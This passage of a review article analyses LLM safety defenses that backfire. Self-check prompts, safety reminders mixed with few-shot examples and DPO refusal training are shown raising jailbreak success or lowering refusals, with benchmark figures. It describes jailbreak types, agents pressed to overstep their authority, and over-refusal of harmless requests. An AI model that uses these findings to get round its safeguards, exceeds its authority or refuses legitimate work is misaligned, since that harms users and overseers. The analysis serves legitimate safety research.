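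For 360 comparisons, the corrected threshold is about 0.014%. The rise from 23 to 55 meets this threshold, with a probability of roughly 0.005% under the same assumption of independence, but the rise from 5 to 15 misses it by a wide margin. A paired test would be better, but it requires data on the outcome of each request. For the AdvBench rise from 3 to 48, the totals are enough, because at most 3 outcomes can have improved and at least 45 must have worsened, so chance is not a serious explanation.

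Comparing the two benchmarks provides a further check. Of the 180 combinations of model, language and form of request, 23 show a rise on HarmBench and 21 on AdvBench. If the rises were scattered at random, about 3 combinations would show a rise on both, but 13 do. These include plain requests to Qwen2.5-7B in all four high-resource languages and the no-refusal prompt on Llama-3.1-70B in English and German. Claude Sonnet 4 has one such combination, the logic jailbreak in Korean, where unsafe answers rose from 7 to 13 on HarmBench and from 13 to 30 on AdvBench. This is more suggestive than the German result, unless the odd AdvBench entry for German does mean a rise from 0 to 19.

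### How much could be the judge

GPT-4o judged the answers on both benchmarks, so the same mistake could affect both sets of results. It had to label replies that might contain a draft, a safety label and a revision, which is a different task from labeling an ordinary answer. It was also one of the six models tested, so it judged its own answers. Atil and colleagues had native speakers label 100 answers in each language except Swahili. Agreement was 0.86 in English and between 0.70 and 0.82 in the other languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

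Suppose that the judge, GPT-4o, made no mistakes without the prompt and that the prompt did not change the true number of harmful answers. To produce the rise from 23 to 55 on Qwen, GPT-4o would have had to wrongly flag 32 of the 177 harmless answers, or 18%. That is high but possible, because a judge's error rate can change a lot with the style of the answers. To produce the rise from 95 to 169 on Llama-3.1-70B, it would have had to wrongly flag 74 of the 105 harmless answers, or 70%, which is very hard to believe. The Llama result is therefore stronger evidence of a backfire, even though the relative increase was larger on Qwen.

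### Separating the check from the answer

A self-check can also run in a separate prompt from the answer. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), a second call, possibly to the same model, receives only the finished text and judges whether it is harmful. The surrounding software can then withhold the text. Because this check only filters output, it cannot backfire as the combined prompt did.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) compared the two arrangements on a related problem. It measured how often a model adopted false facts, preferences or instructions planted in its context.

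When models checked their own answers in the same context, the effect on how often they adopted a planted preference ranged from a 45% relative reduction to a 14% increase on Claude Sonnet 4. Checking in a separate call without the planted text reduced adoption on all eight models tested, by 20% to 79%. On GPT-4o-mini, checking in the same context brought no reduction, while a separate call halved the rate from 50% to 25%. With 20 runs per condition, that is a drop from 10 cases to 5, and adopting a planted preference is a much milder failure than giving a harmful answer. Still, the results favor checking in a separate call that leaves out the planted text.

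Another option is to train the model to check itself and hide the draft from the user. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarize its intended answer, check the summary against safety policies and only then reply. The prompt that backfired on this model used the same order, but here the share of plain harmful requests that got a safe reply rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.4%, according to HarmBench's judge. Averaged over plain requests and seven jailbreaks, it rose from 53% to 95%. Cao and colleagues argue that prompting alone falls short because models don't know safety policies well enough. Their comparison doesn't show whether that is the reason, because they both trained the model and hid its draft.

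*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent test of self-checking, using a defense called Self Eval. On XSTest's 200 unsafe requests, Self Eval lowered the rate of harmful answers from 3.67% to 1.56% on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 2.51% to 3.52%, but that is a difference of about two answers, too few to be real evidence that the defense backfired. Against nine jailbreaks with 50 requests each, Self Eval cut Llama's average rate from 34% to 17.8%. The rate fell for eight and stayed at zero for the ninth.

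Mia and colleagues also tested Self Eval on agents, systems in which a model makes plans, stores notes and uses tools. Under three attacks, harmful final answers fell to zero. But when an attack targeted planning, 93.6% of plans were unsafe with the defense and 91.5% without it. When an attack targeted memory, 95.7% of stored content was unsafe with the defense and 93.2% without it. These differences are too small to show that the defense made anything worse. The results do show that an agent can give a harmless final answer after making an unsafe plan, and it may act on that plan before anyone checks the answer.

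## Safety reminders combined with example conversations

A developer can remind a model to be safe, usually in the system prompt and often next to a few example conversations. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two together on several small models. With one kind of reminder, adding the examples often weakened the reminder's protection, and in two cases it left the model slightly easier to jailbreak than it was with no defense.

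### Two reminders and two sets of examples

A role prompt tells the model what it is. The one in this experiment begins, "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant." A task prompt tells the model what to do, in this case to give "helpful, accurate, and safe responses". Both prompts have a second sentence telling the model to refuse harmful requests, so they are more alike than their names suggest.

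Few-shot examples are short sample exchanges that come before the user's message. Language models tend to continue a pattern, so developers use examples to show the format or tone they want. Wang and colleagues used two sets of three examples. The general set contains harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France and its answer. In the refusal set, the assistant turns down harmful requests, such as one about hacking into someone's account. The general set is worth testing because many developers add such examples for reasons unrelated to safety and need to know whether a reminder still works alongside them.

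The researchers took requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest and SG-Bench (1,442 malicious questions) and put each one into six jailbreaks, so AdvBench's 520 requests became 3,120 attack prompts. Three of the jailbreaks contain instructions to play an unrestricted or evil character. The other three specify how the answer must begin, turn the request into a poem, or rule out the usual ways of refusing. The researchers used another language model, Qwen3Guard, to judge whether each answer was safe.

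The table gives the share of safe answers under attack on AdvBench, so the attack success rate is 100% minus each figure. Pangu is a Huawei model. "Thinking" means Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | No defense | Task prompt | Task + general | Task + refusals | Role prompt | Role + general | Role + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 84.3% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
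| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 52.0% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% |

Both reminders worked well on their own. Adding general examples to the task prompt lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's score by 21.2 points and Llama 2's by 9.7. Adding examples to the role prompt mostly changed scores by a few points in either direction, except in thinking mode.

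This comparison omits two of the weakest models, so it doesn't show how the combinations affect them. Without a defense, DeepSeek-7B-Chat gave safe answers to only 21.7% of the AdvBench attacks and Qwen2.5-7B to 35.4%.

### Did the combination backfire?

A defense backfires only if it leaves the model less safe than it was with no defense. Adding general examples to the task prompt lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's rate of safe answers from 96.5% to 75.3%, which is 3.7 points below its rate with no defense. Out of 3,120 attack prompts, it gave about 655 harmful answers with no defense, 109 with the task prompt alone, and 771 with the task prompt and general examples. Llama 2 also ended up less safe, 3.5 points below its undefended rate.

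The other 18 combinations in the table were all safer than no defense, though some lost much of the reminder's gain. On Qwen3-8B without thinking, for instance, the task prompt improved safety by 17.5 points, but adding the refusal examples reduced that gain by 10.7 points, to 6.8.

Both backfires are small. If we treat the attack prompts as independent, the 95% interval for the rise in harmful answers is roughly 2 to 6 points for Qwen-7B-Chat and 2 to 5 points for Llama 2. The real intervals are wider, because the prompts are 520 requests in six versions each.

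On HarmBench, Llama 2 again ended up less safe than it was without a defense. Its safe-answer rate was 89.7% without a defense, 91.7% with the task prompt, and 85.6% with the task prompt and examples. Qwen-7B-Chat's rate rose from 76.8% to 94.9% with the task prompt, then fell to 80.7% when examples were added, which is still above where it started. The headline 21-point drop comes from Qwen-7B-Chat, but Llama 2 is the better evidence of a backfire.

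Even Llama 2's 3.5-point rise on AdvBench could be due to errors by the judge, Qwen3Guard. If the examples changed only the style of the answers, Qwen3Guard would have to wrongly flag about 4% of the answers it had previously passed as safe to produce the whole rise. Wang and colleagues report no human check of its labels, so an error of this size is quite possible. Explaining Qwen-7B-Chat's 21.2-point loss in the same way would require the judge to wrongly flag 22% of such answers, which is much harder to believe. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that general examples can undo a task prompt, but less safe to conclude that using both is worse than using neither.

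The two models that some combinations made less safe on AdvBench than no defense both date from 2023. Pangu and Qwen3, which are newer, were safer with every combination than with no defense.

### How much do examples help a role prompt?

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. For general examples, they give average changes on AdvBench of +2.0 points with the role prompt and −6.6 with the task prompt. For refusals, the changes are +2.2 and −8.7. However, the task-prompt averages include Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which did badly with examples, while the role-prompt averages leave it out. The +2.0 also appears to leave out Llama 2, whose rate fell slightly. Averaging the same models for both prompts gives the following changes in points.

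| Combination | Without thinking mode (4 models) | With thinking mode (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Role + general | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Role + refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task + general | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| Task + refusals | −6.9 | −8.7 |

The role and task prompts still differ, but the benefit for role prompts is small and appears only when thinking mode is excluded. With thinking mode included, the average change across all four benchmarks is negative for every combination, at −0.6 and −0.9 points for the role prompt and −3.0 and −4.0 points for the task prompt.

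Wang and colleagues conclude that examples should be combined with a role prompt but not with a task prompt. The second recommendation has better support than the first. In thinking mode, the role prompt alone produced 90.8% safe answers, compared with 77.6% when the refusal examples were added.

### Why would examples have opposite effects?

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the role prompt treats the model as if it were working out what kind of assistant it is meant to be. Each example is a piece of evidence, which it combines with the system prompt by Bayes' rule:

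odds of "safe assistant" after an example = odds before × (chance that a safe assistant gives this answer ÷ chance that an unsafe one does)

Suppose the role prompt sets the odds that the assistant is safe at 9 to 1. If a safe assistant is ten times as likely as an unsafe one to refuse a request about hacking, one refusal example raises those odds to 90 to 1.

This argument works for refusals but not for general examples. An unsafe assistant would also say that Paris is the capital of France, so that example should leave the odds at 9 to 1. Yet on Pangu, general examples helped slightly more than refusals did. The argument also doesn't depend on the reminder being a role, so refusal examples should strengthen a task prompt in the same way. But they weakened it on three of the four models without thinking and left the fourth almost unchanged.

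For the task prompt, the explanation is about attention. As a language model produces each new word, it gives every earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights must add up to 1:

weight of one token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Adding examples adds terms to the sum, so the reminder receives a smaller share if the scores stay the same. The researchers argue that the model then follows the reminder less reliably.

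However, this should happen to both reminders. The task prompt is 26 words long and the role prompt is 22. Adding three 25-word examples, the length of the one about Paris, would reduce the task prompt to 26% of the combined text and the role prompt to 23%. If length were the cause, the role prompt should suffer slightly more.

Wang and colleagues add that examples push the task instruction towards the middle of the prompt, where models use information less well, while the role prompt benefits from coming first. But they describe a setup in which the system prompt comes first in both cases, followed by the examples.

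They also say that refusal examples do more damage to the task prompt than general examples because refusals are longer. But the refusal example printed in the paper is 22 words long, which is shorter than the printed general example, although the other two in each set may differ. On Llama 2 and Qwen-7B-Chat, the general examples did more damage than the refusals.

The paper presents some of this reasoning as theorems. One is just Bayes' rule and holds if the model behaves like the assumed reasoner. A supporting lemma, on how widely attention can spread, is a standard fact about probabilities. The "attention dilution" and "initial token advantage" theorems are heuristic arguments. The first assumes that the scores don't change to compensate for the extra text, and neither shows that less attention to a reminder leads to more harmful answers. Wang and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses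 and say they would need to look inside the models to confirm them.

Attention dilution can't explain two safety improvements in the results. With thinking mode off, adding general examples to the task prompt made Qwen3-8B safer by 4.7 points on AdvBench and 8.4 points on HarmBench. These improvements are too large and too consistent to dismiss as noise.

The other exception is the thinking mode, in which examples also weakened the role prompt, by 5.0 points for the general set and 13.2 for the refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives an attack more chances to persuade the model. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) found that thinking modes are usually easier to jailbreak. One automated attack on Qwen3-8B had a success rate on AdvBench of 22.9% without thinking and 40.2% with it. But this doesn't explain why adding examples weakens the role prompt, or why examples of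 refusals weaken it most. One guess is that the examples show answers with no reasoning before them, which conflicts with how the model works in this mode.

A few more runs would help settle the question. Some could replace the examples with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Others could move the examples to a different place in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes SafeEnd, a defense that adds one refusal example at the end of the prompt. It targets attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

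### Reminders without examples

Other tests from 2026 suggest that reminders alone usually help, but by very different amounts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports some of the largest gains. The models had to piece together a harmful aim from information scattered through a long text. A system prompt asking them to consider the harm in the combined information raised the share of safe answers from 68% to 97% on GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% on GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% on GPT-5.2. Two of the three models also refused harmless requests more often.

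The gains were much smaller in Nakao and Takemoto (2026), *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave models control of a simulated hospital robot and sent 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They tested Self-Reminder, a defense that tells the model to be a responsible AI both at the start of the system prompt and after the user's instruction. Across 17 models, the average share of responses that violated medical ethics fell from 90.1% to 84.6%.

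Fifteen of the 17 models improved, by up to 13.0 points. Gemma-3-1B got worse by 3.3 points (9 of 270 instructions) and Phi-4-mini by 0.7 points (2 instructions). Neither change is strong evidence of a backfire.

But this test had little chance of finding that Self-Reminder makes a model less safe, because Nakao and Takemoto used it only on models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of cases. A model that starts at 90% can get worse by at most 10 points. The self-checking prompt did some of its clearest damage on requests that a model had been refusing reliably, and this study did not try Self-Reminder on a model that reliably refused.

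Warnings can also reduce unsafe behavior in agents. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through 1,072 simulated work tasks in which another model pressed them to overstep their authority. Each model did every task twice, with different system prompts. One prompt said the agent was trusted to operate independently within its normal duties. The other warned that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and told the agent to watch for safety risks in its own actions.

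Across both versions, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. The warning lowered the rate for most models and most types of risk. It helped least with misleading information, outside pressure and errors that build up over a long task. The two Claude models had little room to improve, since their rates were already below 10%. Jia and colleagues do not single out any model that got worse.

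However, the experiment had no version with neither message. Telling an agent that it is trusted may make it bolder, in which case part of the difference comes from the trust message. For example, if an agent behaved unsafely in 50% of runs when told that it is trusted, 44% when warned and 42% when told neither, the warning would look like a 6-point improvement even though it had raised the rate by 2 points. The experiment shows that a warning is usually safer than an expression of trust, but it can't rule out that a warning is less safe than no message.

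Yang's study did include runs without a reminder. Putting a short request for a safe answer at the front of the prompt lowered the attack success rate in 68 of 72 comparisons in thinking mode, left it at zero in one and raised it in three. Two of the rises were from zero to 0.8%. The third, from 58.6% to 61.7% on a small DeepSeek model, may be a mistake in the paper. The paper lists 58.6% as the rate on HarmBench but gives the same figure for AdvBench. The two benchmarks also have identical figures for this attack on four other models, so someone probably copied the numbers from one to the other.

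### Telling interference from separate effects

Wang and colleagues did not test the examples without a reminder, so their results cannot show whether the two defenses interfere with each other. General examples might make Qwen-7B-Chat easier to jailbreak on their own, with the task prompt partly offsetting this. Or the examples might be harmless alone but stop the task prompt from working. In the first case, a developer who needs examples for other reasons would still benefit from the task prompt.

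Answering this takes four runs, one with neither defense, one with each alone and one with both:

interaction = rate with both − rate with A − rate with B + rate with neither

If the result is zero, each defense has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) made all four runs for a different pair of defenses. They sent 296 harmful requests to small models that could fetch a web page to help them answer. One defense was a safety warning in the system prompt, in the standard wording written for Llama 2. The other was a line in the tool's description forbidding its use for harmful content. The table shows how often each model fetched the page.

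| Model | Neither | Tool restriction | Warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2% | 56.1% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.6% | 41.2% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.9% | 59.5% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 82.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% |

Qwen2.5-3B fetched the page for 244 harmful requests with the warning and 199 without it, a difference too large to put down to chance. The warning raised the fetch rate by 14.8 points with the restriction and 15.2 points without it, so the two defenses hardly affected each other (the interaction is 70.9 − 82.4 − 56.1 + 67.2 = −0.4 points).

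With both defenses in place, the model fetched the page for 210 requests, which is not clearly different from the 199 with neither. Comparing only these two conditions would have suggested that the defenses did nothing, when one helped and the other hurt. Averaging over the four models would also have hidden the problem, because the warning lowered the average from 67.7% to 62.1%.

After fetching and reading a page, the model can still refuse to give a harmful answer. Nawal and colleagues did not report the final answers for this test, so we don't know whether the warning also led to more harmful answers.

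Reminders and examples can also work well together. When Luo and Han combined Self-Reminder with examples of refusals, the average relative reduction in attack success rose from 18.1% to 30.5%. However, the models' utility score fell by 13.9%, compared with 6.7% for the reminder alone. The larger reduction in attack success fits poorly with a general rule that examples distract a model from its instructions. Self-Reminder may be less vulnerable to such distraction because it normally repeats the reminder after the user's message, so the examples can't come between the two.

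*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), a study of models that accept both images and text, found that most combinations of defenses improved safety. Pairs that made the model more cautious in general also made it less helpful. One of the strongest pairs combined example conversations with further training.

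## Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

A developer can delete a safety reminder that does harm, but further training affects every conversation. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report in *Unintentional Unalignment* that they trained two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests, and that both refused far less often afterwards. They traced the failure to how this kind of training compares pairs of answers.

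### Learning from pairs of answers

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The older approach first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and trains the chat model directly on the pairs, which is simpler and takes less compute.

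Training makes small changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in order to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( p(A) ÷ p(B) ) − ln( p₀(A) ÷ p₀(B) ) ] )

A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to exactly those answers after the prompt. p₀(A) and p₀(B) are the probabilities under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before DPO began. β is a positive number that the developer chooses to control how far the model may drift from the reference, and ln is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

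Only the ratio of p(A) to p(B) changes in this formula during training. The loss falls whenever the ratio rises, and it doesn't matter how. The table shows two imaginary training runs from the same starting point, with β at 0.1.

| | Before training | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All other answers | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
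| Ratio of preferred to rejected | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

Both runs raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's from 2 to 10, and both reach the same loss. But run 1 halves the probability of the preferred answer, and the combined probability of all answers other than these two rises from 0.70 to 0.89. Some of those other answers may be much worse than the rejected one.

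Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The loss goes down, but so does the average log probability of the preferred answers, as probability moves to other answers. They call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Why the preferred answer loses probability

The loss permits run 1, but that doesn't explain why training would end up there. The reason is that both answers depend on the same weights. Let g(A) be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make A more likely, and g(B) the same for B. A DPO update moves the weights along g(A) − g(B), towards A and away from B. For a small step,

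change in ln p(A) = step size × [ g(A)·g(A) − g(A)·g(B) ]

change in ln p(B) = step size × [ g(A)·g(B) − g(B)·g(B) ]

The dot product g(A)·g(B) multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results, so it is large when the two directions are similar. If it is larger than g(A)·g(A), the preferred answer loses probability.

In a toy model with two weights, if g(A) is (1, 1) and g(B) is (3, 1), then g(A)·g(A) is 2, g(A)·g(B) is 4 and g(B)·g(B) is 10. With a step size of 1, ln p(A) changes by 2 − 4 = −2 and ln p(B) by 4 − 10 = −6. Both answers become less likely, and the gap between their log probabilities widens by 4, which lowers the loss. The log probability of a third answer, whose direction is (−1, 1), rises by 2, although that answer appears nowhere in the training data.

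The researchers looked for the effect in the simplest setting they could find, a single prompt with one-word answers. They asked small models whether they would say a given statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. After 5 training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

However, this reversal was brief. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens. In other cases the shift was benign throughout. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", it almost stopped answering "Yes" and mostly answered "yes" instead.

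A model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every token it can write. Razin and colleagues show that, when the preferred and rejected responses are single words, a token gains most if its vector lines up with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share. In Gemma-2B, the resulting vector has a component of only 0.16 in the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training therefore pushes the model very little towards "No" itself, and an unrelated or opposite word can benefit.

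For longer answers, the theory gives a condition under which each possible answer becomes more likely, but developers can't generally use it to predict whether the answers that become more likely will be good or bad. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether training on refusals is dangerous.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, small chat models from Google and Meta that already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and trained the models on 85% of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labeled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers got the same label, another model picked the better one. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

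After one pass through the data with DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Llama refused roughly 150 fewer of the about 370 training requests, far too large a drop to be chance. The rates fell by similar amounts on the requests held back for testing.

This training made no attempt to keep the models helpful, so the result can't be explained by the trade-off developers often make, accepting a little less safety for a more helpful model. Picking the preferred refusal at random, instead of using the other model's choice, had much the same effect.

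The most telling run trained the model only on pairs in which both answers were refusals. The refusal rate still dropped as it had with the full set, even though every preferred answer was a refusal. The researchers compare such pairs to "No" and "Never" because the two refusals differ mostly in wording, so the training signal contains little that favors refusing.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. First, the judge checked only whether the model refused, not how harmful its answers were, so some of the new answers may have been useless or garbled. The paper prints examples of real compliance, though, so at least part of the drop was a true backfire. Second, the researchers chose the largest learning rate (the size of each training step) that still reduced the loss. It was 50 times the rate in their one-word experiments, and a more cautious developer would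 probably see a smaller drop.

This recipe may become riskier as a model learns to refuse more reliably, because more of its answer pairs will be two refusals and fewer will contrast refusing with complying.

### Finding and removing the harmful pairs

To predict which pairs cause trouble, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Before each new token, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Let m(A) be the average of these lists over the preferred answer and m(B) the average over the rejected one. Then

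score = m(A)·m(B) − m(A)·m(A)

This score has the same form as the condition for losing probability, but uses hidden embeddings instead of directions in the weights. A high score means the preferred answer will probably become less likely. Computing it requires only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

The derivation of the measure relies on some rough simplifications. It treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, and it gives every term the same positive weight, although up to about 30% of the true weights were negative.

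The score still worked well. The researchers tested a version that used sums instead of averages on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. They picked groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and in the lowest group the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. The version with sums tends to give high scores to pairs with a long rejected answer, so the researchers switched to averages for the refusal data.

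They then repeated the training with only the lowest-scoring 5% of refusal pairs, about 18 pairs, and this time refusals became more common. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate dropped again.

The researchers compared the filter with two other remedies. One adds a term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. The other replaces the models' own answers with answers from various other models, so that each pair contains one refusal and one non-refusal, as labeled by people. The table shows the average change in the log probability of the preferred answers over each training set.

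| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, extra term for the preferred answer | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the extra term |
| DPO, answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Models trained on the filtered pairs refused more, even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability. Likelihood displacement therefore still occurred, but the filter seems to have changed where the probability went, presumably to other refusals. The extra term prevented the displacement but raised refusals less than the filter did. The probability of the preferred answers is a poor guide to whether training has weakened a model, so developers should count refusals directly.

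Using 18 pairs also means much less training, which by itself could limit the damage. A run with 18 randomly chosen pairs would show how much this matters. It can't be the full explanation, because less training would at best stop refusals from falling, and here they rose. The comparison with other models' answers is harder to interpret, because training on those answers used a fifth of the learning rate.

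Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. Discarding pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals might therefore work nearly as well, without calculating scores.

### Later evidence

Several later papers confirm that preferred answers lose probability under DPO. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), 1,000 passes over 100 pairs lowered the average log probability of preferred answers from −247 to −308 on GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. Rejected answers fell much further, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass still lost more in each of the next three.

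The evidence from models that take images as well as text is weaker. *ACPO* (2026) describes preferred answers whose scores rose at first and then fell, but they ended at about +2 on a scale where 0 should mean no change from the reference model. The answers were apparently still more likely than before training, so this wouldn't count as likelihood displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

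These results concern probabilities rather than harmful answers, and the probability could have gone to something harmless. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), it concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about. In a model that usually refuses, that should favor refusals, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to Llama. It is still unclear where the probability goes.

The best evidence that the effect has limits comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*. They took eight open models with no chat or safety training, taught them to follow instructions, and then ran DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. On Gemma 2, DPO clearly lowered the probability of the preferred answers. Yet across the eight models, it was among the best methods tested at reducing harmful answers to four sets of unsafe requests. It also led to more false refusals and lower-quality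 answers.

This is consistent with the refusal experiment, because the pairs contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones, which is roughly what the CHES filter selects for, and the models rarely refused to begin with. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that at a β of 0.01, Llama-3.1's answers became so poor that its attack success rate no longer indicated how safe it was.

### Proposed fixes

Most of the proposed fixes change the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that a simple modification reduces the displacement and improves general performance. The loss in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* pulls a preferred answer's probability back towards its original value, more strongly the further it has fallen. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method keeps both answers near their original probabilities and gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. It came close to DPO on safety without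 the extra false refusals or the loss of quality, but they have not tested it against jailbreaks yet.

Filtering out very similar pairs discards whatever a model could have learned from them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use these pairs in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. Their method tests small random changes to the weights to find ones that raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. It then combines these changes into an update. The method therefore requires the preferred answer to become more likely, which the DPO loss does not.

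A third approach is to improve the training pairs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) criticizes safety training that reinforces refusals the model would rarely produce naturally. Its method samples several answers from the model and favors those that are safe, natural and helpful. It skips any prompt with no safe answer among the samples.

Tests of these fixes also need a count of false refusals. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects training pairs for safety, includes one on XSTest.

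### Are current training recipes exposed?

A training recipe risks reducing refusals if it runs plain DPO on a model's own answers to unsafe requests and keeps pairs in which both answers are refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa note that companies disclose little about their safety training, so it is hard to know how many developers do this. Razin and colleagues don't claim that the effect is universal, and they point out that developers have used direct preference methods successfully, including for Llama 3. None of these studies shows that a released model became less safe in this way.

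Switching to reinforcement learning may not remove the problem. In GRPO, a widely used method, a model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often became only slightly more likely during this training, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same weakness in agents that use search tools and predicts that the problem gets worse when wrong answers resemble right ones. Both papers are about correct answers rather than refusals, so they give a reason to test safety training with GRPO but don't show that it backfires.

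A simple count of refusals is enough to reveal a drop as large as Llama's, which appeared on the training requests themselves. A smaller drop in refusals confined to one type of request could easily go unnoticed, as could one caused by training for purposes other than safety.

Counting refusals of plain requests can also miss a new weakness to jailbreaks. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B to judge harm more accurately raised one attack's success rate from 81.1% to 90.3%. Degrading that judgment lowered the success rate to 24.4%. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests hardly changed. On three other models, better judgment raised the attack's success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points, and worse judgment lowered it by 1 to 3 points.

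## Filters and prompts that turn away harmless requests

A count of refusals can show that training has weakened a model, but a rise in refusals doesn't prove that a defense works. The model may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. In the second case, some of the harm has shifted from people whom harmful answers would have hurt to people whose legitimate questions now go unanswered.

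A filter can only block requests, so the errors it adds are refusals of harmless ones. The predictability filter, for example, flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Many of these errors do little harm, since someone who wants to kill a Python process can look up the command, but a network administrator trying to stop a break-in has less time to look elsewhere.

Other defenses also have drawbacks for ordinary users. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) tested common jailbreak defenses on seven models and found that none of the main approaches secured both safety and performance. Further training did best overall, but it worked better on some models than on others.

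### Better judgment or more readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two explanations for a rise in refusals. It treats the model as if it scored every request by how harmful the request seems and refused those that scored above a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

The theory describes such a model with two numbers. Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The higher c is, the less readily the model refuses.

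Researchers can work out both numbers without seeing any scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [ z(H) + z(F) ]

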